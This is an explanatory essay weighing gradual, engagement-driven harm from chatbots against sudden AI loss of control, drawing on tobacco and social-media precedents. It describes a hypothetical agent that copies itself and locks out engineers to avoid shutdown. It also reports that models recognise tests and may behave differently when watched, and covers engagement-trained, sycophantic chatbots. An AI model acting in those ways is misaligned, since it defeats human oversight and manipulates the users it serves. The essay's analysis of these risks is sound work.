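# Slow, habit-forming harm from AI compared with sudden AI catastrophe

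## The two claims and what they disagree about

Slow harm and sudden catastrophe are two accounts of how artificial intelligence (AI) could do its worst damage. Slow harm builds up through repeated, ordinary use of a product, without a single defining event. A sudden catastrophe does very large damage in a short time, through one event or a few closely linked ones. People who put slow harm first tend to think of chatbots and social media feeds, which they often compare with cigarettes. People who put sudden catastrophe first are mostly thinking of AI systems that escape human control. Governments and companies have to decide which danger to write rules for, and a rule that suits one can do nothing to prevent the other.

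AI products already reach a large part of the world. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, reports 1.2 billion weekly users. The number of people may be lower because, as Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out, someone with several accounts or devices can be counted more than once. Use is uneven. According to Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026*, 27.5% of people aged 15 to 64 in the Global North had used a generative AI product early in the year, compared with 15.4% in the Global South.

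### Harm from ordinary use

A recommender feed, such as the stream of posts in a social media app, estimates how likely a person is to click on, linger over or reply to each item it could show, and puts the likeliest items at the top. It then records what the person does and uses that record in the next ranking.

A chatbot writes its own material using a language model, a program trained on enormous amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives, then trained further so that the continuations work as answers. In *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, Li, Jiang and Liu (2026) describe feeds and chatbots as versions of one cycle: the service observes a user, infers something, adapts what it presents and gets a new response. A feed relies on clicks and viewing time, while a chatbot has the user's own account of what is wrong and can ask for more. It can also answer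 the user's latest objection in fresh words and, where memory is switched on, bring back details from weeks ago. Li and colleagues suspect that this makes the loop tighter than a feed's, but they offer this as a hypothesis about design, without a measured comparison. The model would not need to retrain on every conversation, because adapting within a conversation or looking up stored notes would be enough.

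Engagement is how much people use a product, measured by time spent, messages sent or return visits. An engagement-driven system is a feed or chatbot that its developers train or tune to increase engagement. High engagement is not harmful in itself, since people also return to things that help them. The worry is dependence, in which a person finds it hard to stop using a product even though it brings little benefit or does harm. This worry is greatest for companion chatbots, which companies offer, or people use, as a friend, partner or confidant. BMJ Group's *Experts warn of a generation learning to form emotional bonds* cites a study in which a third of teenagers used AI companions for social interaction, and one in ten found the AI conversations more satisfying than human ones.

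Suppose a nineteen-year-old falls out with his friends and asks a chatbot whether the quarrel proves that other people cannot be trusted. The reply is kind, plausible, and within the rules. He asks again the next week, and most weeks after that, and each time the chatbot takes his side in words slightly better suited to him. Three years later he talks to it for four hours a day and finds other people tiring. A reviewer could approve any single message in the log. The core of this example comes from Li and colleagues, who present it as an illustration, not as evidence that chatbots generally do this.

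One argument for ranking slow harm first is its scale. If a product with a billion users damages one in a thousand of them, it damages a million people. Another is that the harm could easily go unnoticed. Someone's confidence or friendships can change gradually, with no dramatic moment to report. The harm is also hard to attribute to the product because lonely people seek out chatbots, so a chatbot may be a cause of their isolation, a response to it, or both. And an average across all users can hide a group that is doing badly. Li and colleagues call the resulting blind spot "trajectory neglect". They don't rank slow harm above extinction, but they argue that low visibility is a poor reason for low priority. People who compare AI to tobacco go further and argue that companies profit from the habit that does the damage, so waiting for proof means letting a generation grow up with the product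 first.

### An AI system that people cannot stop

Besides answering questions, an AI agent can pursue a goal someone gives it, planning steps, running code, sending messages and checking the results with little supervision. The fear of sudden catastrophe is mostly about agents. It is usually called loss of control, meaning that AI systems act outside the limits people set, in ways people cannot promptly stop or reverse.

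Writers use "loss of control" to mean very different things. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a review by over 100 experts, reserve it for cases where AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is "either extremely costly or impossible". *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) reproduces a broader definition from the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which covers people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) records the loosest definition, which includes a chatbot getting round one of its own guardrails. Two people arguing about the probability of "loss of control" may therefore have different events in mind, ranging from a nuisance to the end of the world.

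In one possible version of the severe case, an electricity company lets an AI agent manage the computers that balance its grid, with permission to rent servers and rewrite its own code. Training has rewarded the agent for keeping the service up. On a Friday, engineers notice odd behaviour and try to switch it off. Being switched off conflicts with the goal it learned, and it has already copied itself to rented machines and locked the engineers out. By Monday the failure has spread to water and payments, hospitals are running out of generator fuel, and people are dying.

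Bengio and colleagues name three conditions that must all hold for such an event. The agent must have the capabilities, which here are copying itself and evading shutdown. It must have a propensity to use them against its operators' wishes, which in this case comes from misalignment, a gap between the goal it learned and the goal its developers intended. And people must have deployed it somewhere that matters, with the access to do damage. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) loosens the second condition, arguing that once an advanced system has enough access and permissions, an ordinary malfunction could set off the same chain of events, even if researchers had solved misalignment. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) adds that people can lose control through disruption alone, without any AI system gaining it, as when a power grid stays down and no one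 controls it.

That weekend would be terrible, but it would fall far short of an existential catastrophe, which means human extinction or a permanent collapse of humanity's prospects. To cause one, the systems would have to defeat every attempt at recovery, everywhere. People can rank this danger first without thinking it likely, because humanity would get no second chance. Doctors learned what cigarettes do by studying smokers, and governments could then act on the findings, but after an extinction nobody would be left to act. On this view, even a modest probability deserves attention now, before there is any harm to study.

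### Speed, severity, certainty and reversibility

The two claims differ on at least four questions: how fast the harm arrives, how severe it is, how certain it is, and whether anyone can reverse it. Arguments about them often go unresolved because they involve all four questions at once. The answer to one question doesn't determine the others, so a slow harm can still be severe.

Slow harm can still be severe. Cigarettes take decades to kill, but they have killed a great many people. Atoosa Kasirzadeh's *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) describes a slow route that also ends in existential catastrophe, because many smaller AI harms compound until society can no longer absorb a shock. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, a security research centre at Stanford University, compares AI to nuclear winter, a cascade through connected systems, rather than to a nuclear strike.

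Sudden harm is not always fatal either, because a loss of control of any severity can happen fast. Stix and colleagues placed twelve loss-of-control scenarios from the literature on two scales, severity (how many people an event affects, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to interrupt), and sorted them into degrees. "Deviation" covers events that cause some harm or inconvenience and are fairly easy to contain. An agent that wipes a firm's database in seconds would belong there if a technician could restore it within hours. "Bounded" loss of control causes great damage that people can still contain with great difficulty, as with the grid. Only "strict" loss of control is permanent and as severe as extinction.

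Reversibility is also a separate question. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) observes that an irrecoverable loss of control need not kill anyone and could instead leave humanity marginalised indefinitely. Slow harms also vary in how reversible they are. A company can change its chatbot's replies overnight, but it cannot give a user back the years from age fifteen to eighteen. Lost skill falls somewhere in between. Bengio and colleagues cite a clinical study in which doctors' ability to detect tumours without AI was about 6% lower after several months of working with it. Practice might restore that ability, provided the hospital still wants doctors who can work without AI.

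The common contrast between present, proven harm and future, speculative harm is only half right. The mass use of chatbots is certain, but how much harm it causes is much less certain. Bengio and colleagues, who reviewed evidence published before December 2025, found some studies that associated heavy companion use with loneliness, others in which chatbots reduced loneliness, and others with no measurable effect. They found no clear evidence that chatbots cause any particular mental health condition. On loss of control, they report that some experts find human extinction plausible, while others think AI systems will never have the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. The doubt about slow harm is therefore mainly about whether chatbots cause it and how large it is, while the doubt about sudden catastrophe includes whether it can happen at all.

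### Harm to a person and harm to a society

"Slow harm" covers two different worries. One is about individuals, such as a habit that crowds out other things, dependence on an AI companion, or a skill that fades from lack of use. The other is about society, particularly people losing influence over the institutions that govern them. Jan Kulveit and co-authors call this gradual disempowerment, in which AI replaces people in the economy, culture and the state, and people's influence over each shrinks as they stop being needed.

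The tobacco comparison belongs to the first worry. Claims Journal's *If AI Is Addictive, Where Does The Responsibility Lie* (2026) makes this comparison in discussing who should be held responsible for a product that its users cannot stop using. Much of the academic writing on slow AI risk, including Kasirzadeh's and Kulveit's, is about the second worry. People in the debate often switch between the two and treat a finding about one as if it applied to the other.

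Harm to individual users and a public's loss of control over its country can each occur without the other. Suppose every citizen uses an excellent AI adviser, never overuses it and makes better decisions as a result, while ministries, banks and newspapers quietly hand their work to similar systems. Nobody is addicted to anything, yet in twenty years the people may find they have little means of changing how their country runs. Conversely, a product could make several million people miserable and leave parliaments, courts and markets working exactly as before. An age limit or a warning label might help in the second case but would do nothing in the first.

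Slow harm could make a catastrophe more likely. People who have stopped exercising judgement may be worse at overseeing AI systems in hospitals or government, and weak oversight is one way to lose control of those systems. Bengio and colleagues mention this route and call the wider idea, that individual losses could add up until they tip a whole society, highly speculative for now. They also distinguish "active" loss of control, where AI systems undermine their overseers, from a "passive" kind, where people come to rely on AI for so many decisions that they gradually lose control. The passive kind is a slow harm to society, so readers can't tell from the phrase "loss of control" alone which side of the debate a writer is on.

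### The main camps

One camp treats AI as a public health problem. It includes psychologists, clinicians and, increasingly, lawyers for people who say a chatbot harmed them. *A Million Crisis Chats Weekly* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes an October 2026 conference in North Carolina where Dalia Hashad declared "a public health emergency" over chatbots' psychological effects. Hashad is from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that has long campaigned about extinction risk. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that Florida has sued OpenAI and that the companion service Character.AI has settled claims.

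A second camp worries most about loss of control and extinction. Its best-known text is a one-sentence statement published by the Center for AI Safety in May 2023, which listed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, as well as the heads of the companies building the most advanced systems.

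Some critics think this fear is misdirected. Scientific American's *AI Is an Existential Threat*, a 2023 essay from an applied ethics centre in Boston, argues that the real loss is of judgement, chance encounters and critical thinking, which people give up as they hand decisions to algorithms. The essay also relied on the claim that AI could not plan and pursue subordinate goals. That claim is harder to defend now that companies sell agents to do this, but the argument about judgement doesn't depend on it. Kasirzadeh and Kulveit, by contrast, take existential risk seriously but expect it to develop gradually. Others, many of them in industry and venture capital, reject both fears and want AI to advance as fast as possible for the sake of wealth and medicine.

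Some writers don't think the two camps are opposed. Nicholas Carlini, a security researcher who wrote *Machines of Ruthless Efficiency* (2025) between jobs at Google and Anthropic, puts the dangers on one spectrum. He argues that more capable models move the world along it, from addictive content made for each individual to human extinction. He asks the two coalitions to stop fighting and convince everyone else that there is reason to worry. His request is sensible, but the spectrum fits habit-forming products less well than cyberattacks or job loss, because social media feeds held people's attention for years with software far weaker than a modern chatbot. A commentary in Psychiatric Times (2025) joins the claims more directly by comparing chatbot dependence with drug dependence and then calling chatbots a threat to the survival of the species.

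### What different kinds of evidence can show

The history of tobacco and social media can show how companies and regulators behave when a profitable product does harm slowly, but not that chatbots do such harm. Theory can describe how ordinary use could lead to dependence, or a misaligned agent to catastrophe, and identify what would have to be true at each step, but it gives little idea of how likely either path is.

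Randomised trials are the best guide to cause because they assign people to conditions by chance, which lets researchers credit differences in outcome to the condition. But most trials last weeks, and the feared harm would develop over years. With surveys over time, usage records and case reports, researchers can follow people for longer and catch rare outcomes, but they cannot be sure that heavy users were not already different.

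For agents, the closest equivalents are laboratory tests and reports of real incidents, which show what a particular system did in a particular setting. Bengio and colleagues report that models now regularly identify evaluation prompts as tests, so good behaviour in tests may not carry over to normal use, a problem drug trials don't have. Expert forecasts can address events with no precedent, but nobody can yet score the most important ones.

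Trials and surveys are almost entirely about slow harm to individuals, while tests, incidents and forecasts are mostly about sudden catastrophe. There is very little evidence of either kind about slow harm to society, and the case for it relies heavily on theory.

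## Tobacco and social media as precedents

Researchers took half a century to measure what cigarettes do to lifelong smokers, and most governments were slow to act on the findings. People who worry about habit-forming AI fear similar delays. Social media is a closer precedent than tobacco because its feeds are also driven by engagement, but the evidence about it is newer, and much of the argument over its harms has taken place in court.

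### How researchers proved that smoking kills

Death certificates in England and Wales recorded 612 deaths from lung cancer in 1922 and 9,287 in 1947. Some doctors attributed the rise to better diagnosis. Others suspected exhaust fumes, dust from tarred roads, or cigarettes. *Smoking and Carcinoma of the Lung* (Doll and Hill, 1950) tested whether cigarettes were linked to the disease with a case-control study, which compares the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't.

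Their interviewers visited patients in twenty London hospitals. For each patient with lung cancer, they also questioned one without cancer, of the same sex and about the same age, usually in the same hospital. This produced 649 pairs of men and 60 pairs of women. Nearly all the men had smoked, so the useful comparison was between the few who hadn't: 2 of the 649 men with lung cancer (0.3%) and 27 of the 649 without it (4.2%). The odds of having smoked were roughly fourteen times higher among the men with cancer, who included about 324 smokers for every non-smoker, compared with about 23 among the other men.

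An association like this could arise without smoking causing cancer. But the patients had started smoking before they fell ill, so the disease had not caused the habit, and Doll and Hill could not think of anything that would make people start smoking and then give them lung cancer "20 to 50 years later". They concluded that smoking was an important factor in causing the disease, even though they did not know which substance in the smoke was responsible (arsenic was one candidate) and had found, oddly, that inhaling seemed to make no difference.

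Doll was surprised by the "great reluctance" of most cancer researchers and doctors to accept the finding (quoted in Thun, 2005, *When truth is unwelcome*). About 80% of British doctors smoked in the 1950s, according to *The hazards of smoking and the benefits of cessation* (Jha, 2020), a review of the evidence from rich countries. The sceptics also reasonably objected that people with lung cancer might try harder to recall past smoking. Doll and Hill could partly answer this objection, because patients whom doctors had wrongly suspected of having lung cancer reported much the same smoking habits as the comparison group.

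A better method was to ask people about smoking before they fell ill. In 1951 the researchers sent a questionnaire to British doctors, who were easy to trace because they had to stay on the medical register to practise. Usable replies came from 34,439 men, and *Mortality in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2004) reports what happened to them over the next fifty years. By 1954 the early deaths had confirmed the link with lung cancer. Over the whole period, lung cancer killed 17 per 100,000 lifelong non-smokers a year and 249 per 100,000 cigarette smokers, according to *Mortality from cancer in relation to smoking* (Doll, Peto and colleagues, 2005). Among men who smoked 25 or more a day, the rate was 415. Coincidence was a less plausible explanation because the risk rose with the amount smoked.

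The United States government took a position on smoking in 1964. Surgeon General Luther Terry had appointed a committee of people who had never taken a side on tobacco. They reviewed more than 7,000 articles in fourteen months, and Terry released their report on a Saturday to limit its effect on the stock market, according to the National Library of Medicine's *The 1964 Report on Smoking and Health*. CDC's *A History of the Surgeon General's Reports on Smoking and Health* states that the committee concluded smoking caused lung cancer in men and probably in women.

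### The delay between smoking and dying

The evidence was less certain for women because American women had taken up smoking later than men, and most of those in the big studies had started after their early teens. When a study of a million Americans, set up in 1959, found a much higher risk in men who smoked but not in women, the tobacco industry used the result to argue that smoking didn't cause disease at all. Deaths lagged decades behind the habit. According to Jha, Americans averaged one cigarette a day in 1910, four in 1930 and ten in 1950, but lung cancer deaths did not peak until after 1990 in men and about 2005 in women.

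The same delay made smoking look almost harmless in old people. In the 1950s, British doctors in their seventies and eighties who smoked cigarettes died at only 1.16 times the rate of non-smokers. By the 1990s the ratio for that age group was 2.83. Doll and colleagues attribute the change mainly to how long and how heavily the men had smoked. Most of the later group had smoked cigarettes since youth, while many of the earlier group had not. In the 1980s researchers still greatly underestimated the toll, because nobody had yet followed a population of lifelong cigarette smokers to the end of their lives. When Doll and colleagues did so, they found that persistent smokers born between 1900 and 1930 died about ten years younger than non-smokers. Men who stopped at 50 gained back about six of those years, and those who stopped at 30 gained back nearly all of them.

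Tobacco kills more than 7 million people a year, including over 1.6 million non-smokers who breathed other people's smoke, according to the World Health Organization's summary *Tobacco and nicotine* (2026). A single event with that death toll would rank among the worst disasters in history.

### What made cigarettes addictive, and what made people stop

The smoke from older forms of tobacco, such as pipes and cigars, was harsh enough to discourage people from inhaling it deeply. From about 1930, American manufacturers changed how they processed cigarette tobacco, which made the smoke easier to inhale and brought nicotine and cancer-causing chemicals deeper into the lungs. Jha thinks companies probably designed the modern cigarette to start people smoking and keep them addicted, but he is cautious about this because much of the industry's own research remains closed to outsiders.

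Tobacco companies later sold filtered and "low-tar" cigarettes as a safer choice. Many filters had tiny holes that let in air, so testing machines measured less tar. Smokers covered the holes with their lips or fingers and inhaled more deeply, and the cigarettes turned out to be no safer than others. This history is probably relevant to any proposal to make an addictive product safe by redesigning it.

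Smoking in the United States and Britain began a long decline at about the time of the official reports of the early 1960s. In Britain, 80% of men smoked in 1950 and fewer than 30% did by 2005 (Kinlen, 2005, *Sir Richard Doll, epidemiologist*). Warnings helped, but WHO rates taxes as the most cost-effective way to reduce tobacco use, especially among young people and those on low incomes. Only 41 countries tax tobacco at the level WHO recommends, 75% or more of the retail price. Bans are more common, with 68 countries prohibiting all tobacco advertising and promotion and 79 having comprehensive smoke-free laws. WHO's member states adopted a tobacco control treaty in 2003, 53 years after Doll and Hill's first paper, and it now has 183 parties.

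Lawsuits came late as well. Almost every American state sued the tobacco companies in the 1990s, largely to recover the cost of treating sick smokers. The main settlement, in 1998, covered 46 states. Stan puts the combined cost of the settlements at hundreds of billions of dollars and credits them with changing how companies marketed and sold cigarettes, including by ending advertising aimed at minors. The states could rely on existing science, since the Surgeon General had established three decades earlier that smoking causes disease.

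### The Los Angeles verdict

Courts have begun to hold social media companies liable for harm before scientists agree about it. On 25 March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta, which owns Instagram, and Google, which owns YouTube, negligent in a case brought by a 20-year-old woman known in court as Kaley. She had started using YouTube at six and Instagram at eleven. She told the jury that she used to run to the school bathroom to check how many "likes" her posts had, and that she became depressed and preoccupied with her appearance. Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) reports that the jurors awarded her $3 million in compensation and another $3 million in punitive damages, and made Meta responsible for 70% of the total.

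Under Section 230, a 1996 federal law, internet companies aren't legally responsible for what their users post, so her lawyers sued over the design of the apps instead, as someone might sue over a car with faulty brakes. They pointed to endless feeds, autoplaying videos, constant notifications and filters that alter a user's face.

They also had documents, including one from Meta that said that to succeed with teenagers "we must bring them in as tweens". Another showed that eleven-year-olds were four times as likely to keep returning to Instagram as to competing apps, although Instagram's minimum age is thirteen. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, testified that keeping young users safe had always been a priority.

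These documents are good evidence of what the company knew and wanted, but much weaker evidence of what its app did to Kaley. Her medical records described emotional and physical abuse at home, and her therapist had never recorded social media as a factor in her problems. The jurors had to decide, among other things, whether her compulsive use was a "substantial factor" in those problems, a standard that allows for other causes. Even then they split ten to two after days of deliberation, according to ABA Journal's *Verdicts against Meta, YouTube reshape legal protections for Big Tech* (2026), which also notes that social media addiction has no agreed definition.

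The verdict therefore establishes, for legal purposes, that negligent design contributed to one person's suffering. It doesn't measure how often such design harms other users, or how much. A trial also lacks a comparison group, because nobody can observe how Kaley would have fared in the same home without Instagram. For the same reason, a win for Meta would not have shown that Instagram is safe for children.

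The judgment may not stand. The trial judge refused the companies' requests for a new trial in June, and both filed notices of appeal in July. According to ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026), their lawyers had not yet set out their arguments, though Section 230 came up throughout the trial. Eric Goldman, a law professor at Santa Clara University, told ABA Journal that a higher court could reduce or overturn the verdicts. The case attracted so much attention, despite a $6 million award that was small for two companies worth trillions, because about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending when the jury reported.

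### Meta's settlement with the states

Meta agreed to pay far more in August. Four states had taken it to trial in Oakland, California, over harm to children, and less than ten days later it settled with 52 attorneys general, the chief legal officers of US states, territories and the District of Columbia. *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026) puts the total at up to $17.1 billion, of which about $12 billion is guaranteed and the rest depends on Meta's rivals accepting similar restrictions and making comparable payments. Meta's own figures, in *Our Agreement With Bipartisan Attorneys General* (2026), are slightly higher, at $12.7 billion plus $5.3 billion tied to YouTube and TikTok. Meta denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing, so the settlement establishes even less about cause than the verdict does.

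But its practical effects could be greater. Most of the terms last ten years and apply to users under eighteen in the participating states and territories. Teenagers can spend two hours a day on Facebook and Instagram combined, unless a parent lifts the limit, and by default they cannot open either app's feeds between midnight and 6 a.m. Meta must mute most notifications during school hours, hide the number of likes, and interrupt teenagers with a prompt after every 15 minutes of continuous use. It must also get better at detecting children who lie about their age. Private messages are exempt from the time limits so that teenagers can stay in touch with friends and family.

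The list doesn't include infinite scroll, as Jennifer King of Stanford University pointed out to Bansal and Hendrix. The personalised feed also stays on unless a teenager chooses a feed without recommendations or a parent insists on one. The settlement mostly limits use of a product whose basic design stays the same, which may still help by preventing teenagers from scrolling at 3 a.m.

The limits could fail in the way low-tar cigarettes did. Smokers got round the filters, and teenagers may get round the limits by moving to another app. Meta makes this argument when it urges TikTok and YouTube to join. It has an obvious interest in seeing competitors restricted, although it would also owe about $5 billion more if they signed up. An independent auditor will have access to Meta's internal data and could find out whether teenagers benefit. But the auditor's recommendations don't bind the company,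 and Jeff Allen of the Integrity Institute, a non-profit that studies social platforms, expects the states to have to keep the reports confidential. If he is right, the public may learn little about how ten years of limits affected millions of teenagers.

The agreement doesn't end the litigation. It settles the states' claims, while individuals and school districts can continue with theirs.

### Where chatbots resemble cigarettes

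Tobacco companies and chatbot companies both need customers who come back, but chatbot companies have a less direct incentive to increase use. A cigarette maker earns something on each extra packet. When a chatbot company charges a flat monthly fee, extra replies bring in no more revenue but add to its computing bill, so a subscriber who talks for four hours a day may be less profitable than one who asks two questions. Advertising would make the business more like a social media company's, because longer sessions would then bring in more money.

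Young users matter to both industries. Starting to smoke early is dangerous in itself. Jha compares a person who smokes one pack a day from age 15 to 45 with another who smokes two a day from 30 to 45. Both smoke the same total, but the first is far more likely to get lung cancer. Nobody knows whether anything similar is true of chatbots. It seems plausible for companion chatbots, since people learn in their teens how to make friends and recover from quarrels, and many teenagers already turn to chatbots for company. Doll and Hill also started with a plausible idea about smoking, which they then tested by counting patients.

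The delay before harm appears is probably the most useful part of the comparison. ChatGPT was released in November 2022, so its earliest users have had it for only about four years. A study that followed new smokers for four years would have found very little lung cancer, so short studies that find no harm from chatbots are weak evidence that a lifetime of use is safe. Taken too far, though, this reasoning would make every new product suspect forever, because any lack of evidence could mean that the harm hasn't appeared yet. It also applies poorly to some of the harms people fear most, such as a chatbot deepening someone's crisis, where the effect could appear within days.

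The comparison has the least evidence behind it on what companies know. Lawsuits made Meta's internal documents public, and plaintiffs hope to find similar material about chatbots. Stan counted more than twenty lawsuits pending against OpenAI in June 2026, besides the one from Florida. Until such cases produce documents, the claim that AI companies are knowingly hiding harm rests mainly on their having similar reasons to hide it as tobacco companies had.

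### Where the comparison breaks down

Doll and Hill could count lung cancer deaths because doctors could confirm the disease and it appeared on death certificates. It was also rare in non-smokers. At the rates in the British doctors study, about 93% of lung cancer deaths among smokers would not have happened if smokers had died of the disease at the same rate as non-smokers. The harms attributed to chatbots, such as loneliness, depression and dependence, are common even without chatbots and have many causes.

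Suppose, for illustration, that heavy use of a companion chatbot raised the share of users with depression from 10% to 12%. Five out of six depressed users would have been depressed anyway, and no doctor or jury could tell which ones. Among a hundred million heavy users, the increase would mean two million extra cases, which would matter a great deal for public health but still be hard to detect.

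Slow harm from chatbots would be hard to find partly because heavy use and depression could have a common cause. Loneliness is an obvious candidate. Doll and Hill could dismiss this kind of explanation in their 1950 study because they couldn't think of anything that would lead people both to smoke and to develop cancer decades later. Copying their study with chatbot users would therefore prove much less than the original did.

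Chatbots also do people good. WHO recognises no safe level of exposure to tobacco, so a health ministry can aim for as little smoking as possible without knowing which features of cigarettes do the damage. That aim would not make sense for chatbots, which help people write, study and find out what a rash might be, and which made users less lonely in some studies. A tax on every message would discourage students as well as people who can't stop using chatbots. Rules for chatbots would have to target particular features or users, as the Meta settlement tries to do, so regulators would need to know which features cause harm.

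Chatbots change too quickly for a study like the fifty-year one of British doctors. Cigarettes changed over that period too, but a man who smoked in 1951 and again in 1971 was still inhaling burnt tobacco. A chatbot can get a new model, a memory and a different manner within months, so a five-year study may end up describing a product that no longer exists. Fast change also helps users, because a company can remove a harmful feature in an afternoon, whereas no tobacco company ever found a way to make smoke harmless. Researchers could adapt by recording which version people used and which features were switched on. They would need to begin soon, since Doll and Hill's successors could measure the full toll of smoking only because the study had started in 1951.

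Finally, governments can tax cigarettes, restrict their sale and print a photograph of a diseased lung on the packet without deciding what anyone may say. But a rule about how warmly a chatbot may talk to a lonely adult regulates speech, and in the United States it could be challenged under the First Amendment. Section 230, a separate defence, is probably weaker for chatbot companies than for social media companies, because a chatbot company's own program writes the replies. Stan reports that courts have already rejected Section 230 defences in chatbot cases. Plaintiffs may therefore find it easier to get a chatbot company into court than Kaley's lawyers did with Meta, but they would still have to show that the chatbot caused the harm.

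## Theory: how training for engagement can build a habit

If a company repeatedly tests many versions of its product and keeps the ones people use most, the product can become habit-forming even if nobody at the company wants addicted users.

### The engagement loop

A company records what people do with its product: what they click, whether they reply, how they rate an answer, and whether they come back the next day. It then trains its software to produce more of whatever raised those numbers. If the training works, people use the product more, and the company uses what they do with the new version in the next round of training.

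*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports A/B tests of a new training method for Pinterest's home feed. These randomised trials compared the new version with the old one on 1.5% of the feed's traffic over three to four weeks. The measures included total time spent, the number of people active each day, week and month, and actions such as saving a picture. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes A/B tests of every model update for chatbots already in public use. The main measures of success were how many people engaged and how much active users engaged.

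The fullest early account comes from Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters. In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) labelled millions of the app's replies by what the user did next. In one scheme, a reply counted as good if the user kept chatting and bad if it was among the last before they left. The researchers used these labels to train a reward model, a second program that estimates how good a reply is. The chatbot then drafted four replies to every message, and the user saw only the one the reward model scored highest.

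Conversations became up to 70% longer. In a thirty-day test, the best reward model raised the share of new users still chatting on the last day by 30%, compared with the same chatbot without it. The choice of label evidently affected conversation length and retention, the share of users who come back, differently. A reward model that favoured replies likely to keep the chat going lengthened conversations by 23.6% and raised retention by 12.1%. Another, which avoided the kind of reply that users asked the chatbot to redo, lengthened conversations by only 3.6% but raised retention by 24.7%.

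Heavy users can also dominate this kind of training. In Chai's data, each conversation appeared once for every reply, so a chat of a hundred turns produced fifty times as many examples as a chat of two, and people who had quit the app produced no new ones. Irvine and colleagues had not yet retrained the chatbot itself on new conversations, though they said they aimed to. Their chatbot was also far weaker than today's.

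None of this proves that anyone became dependent, since people also talk longer to a better chatbot.

### How past use raises the appeal of present use

*A Theory of Rational Addiction* (Becker and Murphy, 1988) models a person whose enjoyment of a good depends partly on how much of it he has consumed before. Past use builds up a stock, S, which grows with current use, c, and fades at a rate δ, so it changes by c − δS. He is potentially addicted if using more now leads him to use more later. This requires a larger stock to raise the appeal of further use by more than it raises the full cost, which includes the harm to his own future. With harmful goods he also develops tolerance, so the same amount satisfies him less than it once did, even though he wants it more.

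Suppose each hour a man spends with a chatbot adds one unit to his habit, and a fifth of the habit fades each week. At 10 units he chats for two hours a week, which exactly replaces what fades. At 11 units he chats for 2.3 hours while 2.2 units fade, so his habit and his use both slowly grow. At 9 units he chats for 1.7 hours while 1.8 units fade, and the habit eventually disappears. Two lonely weeks could take him from 9 units to 11. Becker and Murphy call such a tipping point an unstable steady state, and use it to explain why a divorce or a lost job can start a lasting addiction, and why most people smoke either heavily or not at all.

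A chatbot with a memory fits this model rather well, since each conversation gives it more to draw on in the next. But so does a good doctor, who learns more about a patient with each visit. Becker and Murphy say people can be addicted to work, music and religion, and they allow for addictions that benefit a person.

The word "rational" is the controversial part. The addict in this theory foresees everything and carries on because, on balance, he prefers to. A government would then have reason to protect other people from his habit, but not to protect him. *Is Addiction "Rational"?* tested whether smokers look ahead, using tax rises that American states had passed but not yet brought into force. Earlier evidence for the theory turned out to be very fragile, but cigarette consumption did fall once a future rise had been announced. So smokers do think about the future, but that doesn't mean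 they are content with how much they smoke.

### A self that continues and a self that would stop

*The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) begins with a guest at a party who finishes a bowl of crisps. The host kindly refills it, although the guest was hoping the host would take it away. The paper models each user as having two selves. The reflective self decides whether to open the app and knows what the visit is worth. The impulsive self reacts to each item as it comes, and if an item appeals to it, the user moves on to the next one before the reflective self can decide whether to continue.

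Suppose someone opens a feed to see a friend's news. That item is worth 3 to her, net of the time it takes, and each later item is worth −0.5 because she would rather have spent the time elsewhere. After each item, she continues on impulse with probability p, so she sees 1 + p + p² + … = 1/(1 − p) items on average. Of these, p/(1 − p) come after the first, so her expected net value is 3 − 0.5 × p/(1 − p).

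| Chance that impulse continues (p) | Expected items | Expected net value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2 | +2.5 |
| 0.75 | 4 | +1.5 |
| 6/7 (about 0.86) | 7 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 10 | −1.5 |

As p rises from 0.5 to 0.9, her use increases fivefold and a gain of 2.5 becomes a loss of 1.5. An analyst who saw only the middle column would report steady improvement.

The bottom row assumes a user who misjudges herself. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the reflective self foresees the whole visit and stays away once its expected value drops below zero. As the pull towards one more item, which they call moreishness, grew stronger, her use would climb to seven items and then drop to none, as when a devoted user suddenly deletes her account. They prove that if a platform can vary only moreishness, the setting that maximises use leaves the user with a net value of exactly zero. Someone who underestimated her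 own impulses would keep opening the app at 0.9 and be worse off each time.

The argument is uncomfortable because the platform in it is trying to please its users. It goes wrong only because it treats their behaviour as proof of what they want. A rule of "less is better" would not fix this, because people also stay longer when the content improves, and some content is both more valuable and harder to stop consuming. With such content, use and value can rise together for a while and then diverge. Session length doesn't show where that happens, so the platform needs other evidence of whether people are glad they stayed.

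Kleinberg and colleagues don't claim to have modelled addiction, since past visits don't change the user in their model. In Becker and Murphy's model, past use does affect the addict, but the addict has no regrets. A convincing account of dependence would probably need both lasting effects of past use and regret, along with the psychologists' distinction between wanting something and liking it. The numbers in these examples are invented, so it would take experiments to find out whether a real chatbot is nearer the top or the bottom of the table.

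### Training a chatbot on approval

The usual worry about training's effect on a chatbot's manner is sycophancy, the tendency to flatter users and affirm what they believe. *Position* (2026) argues that ratings collected over short periods reward affirmation, so a model learns to treat comforting people and agreeing with them as the same thing. Li and colleagues suggest that agreeable replies may also encourage users to return and to confide more each time.

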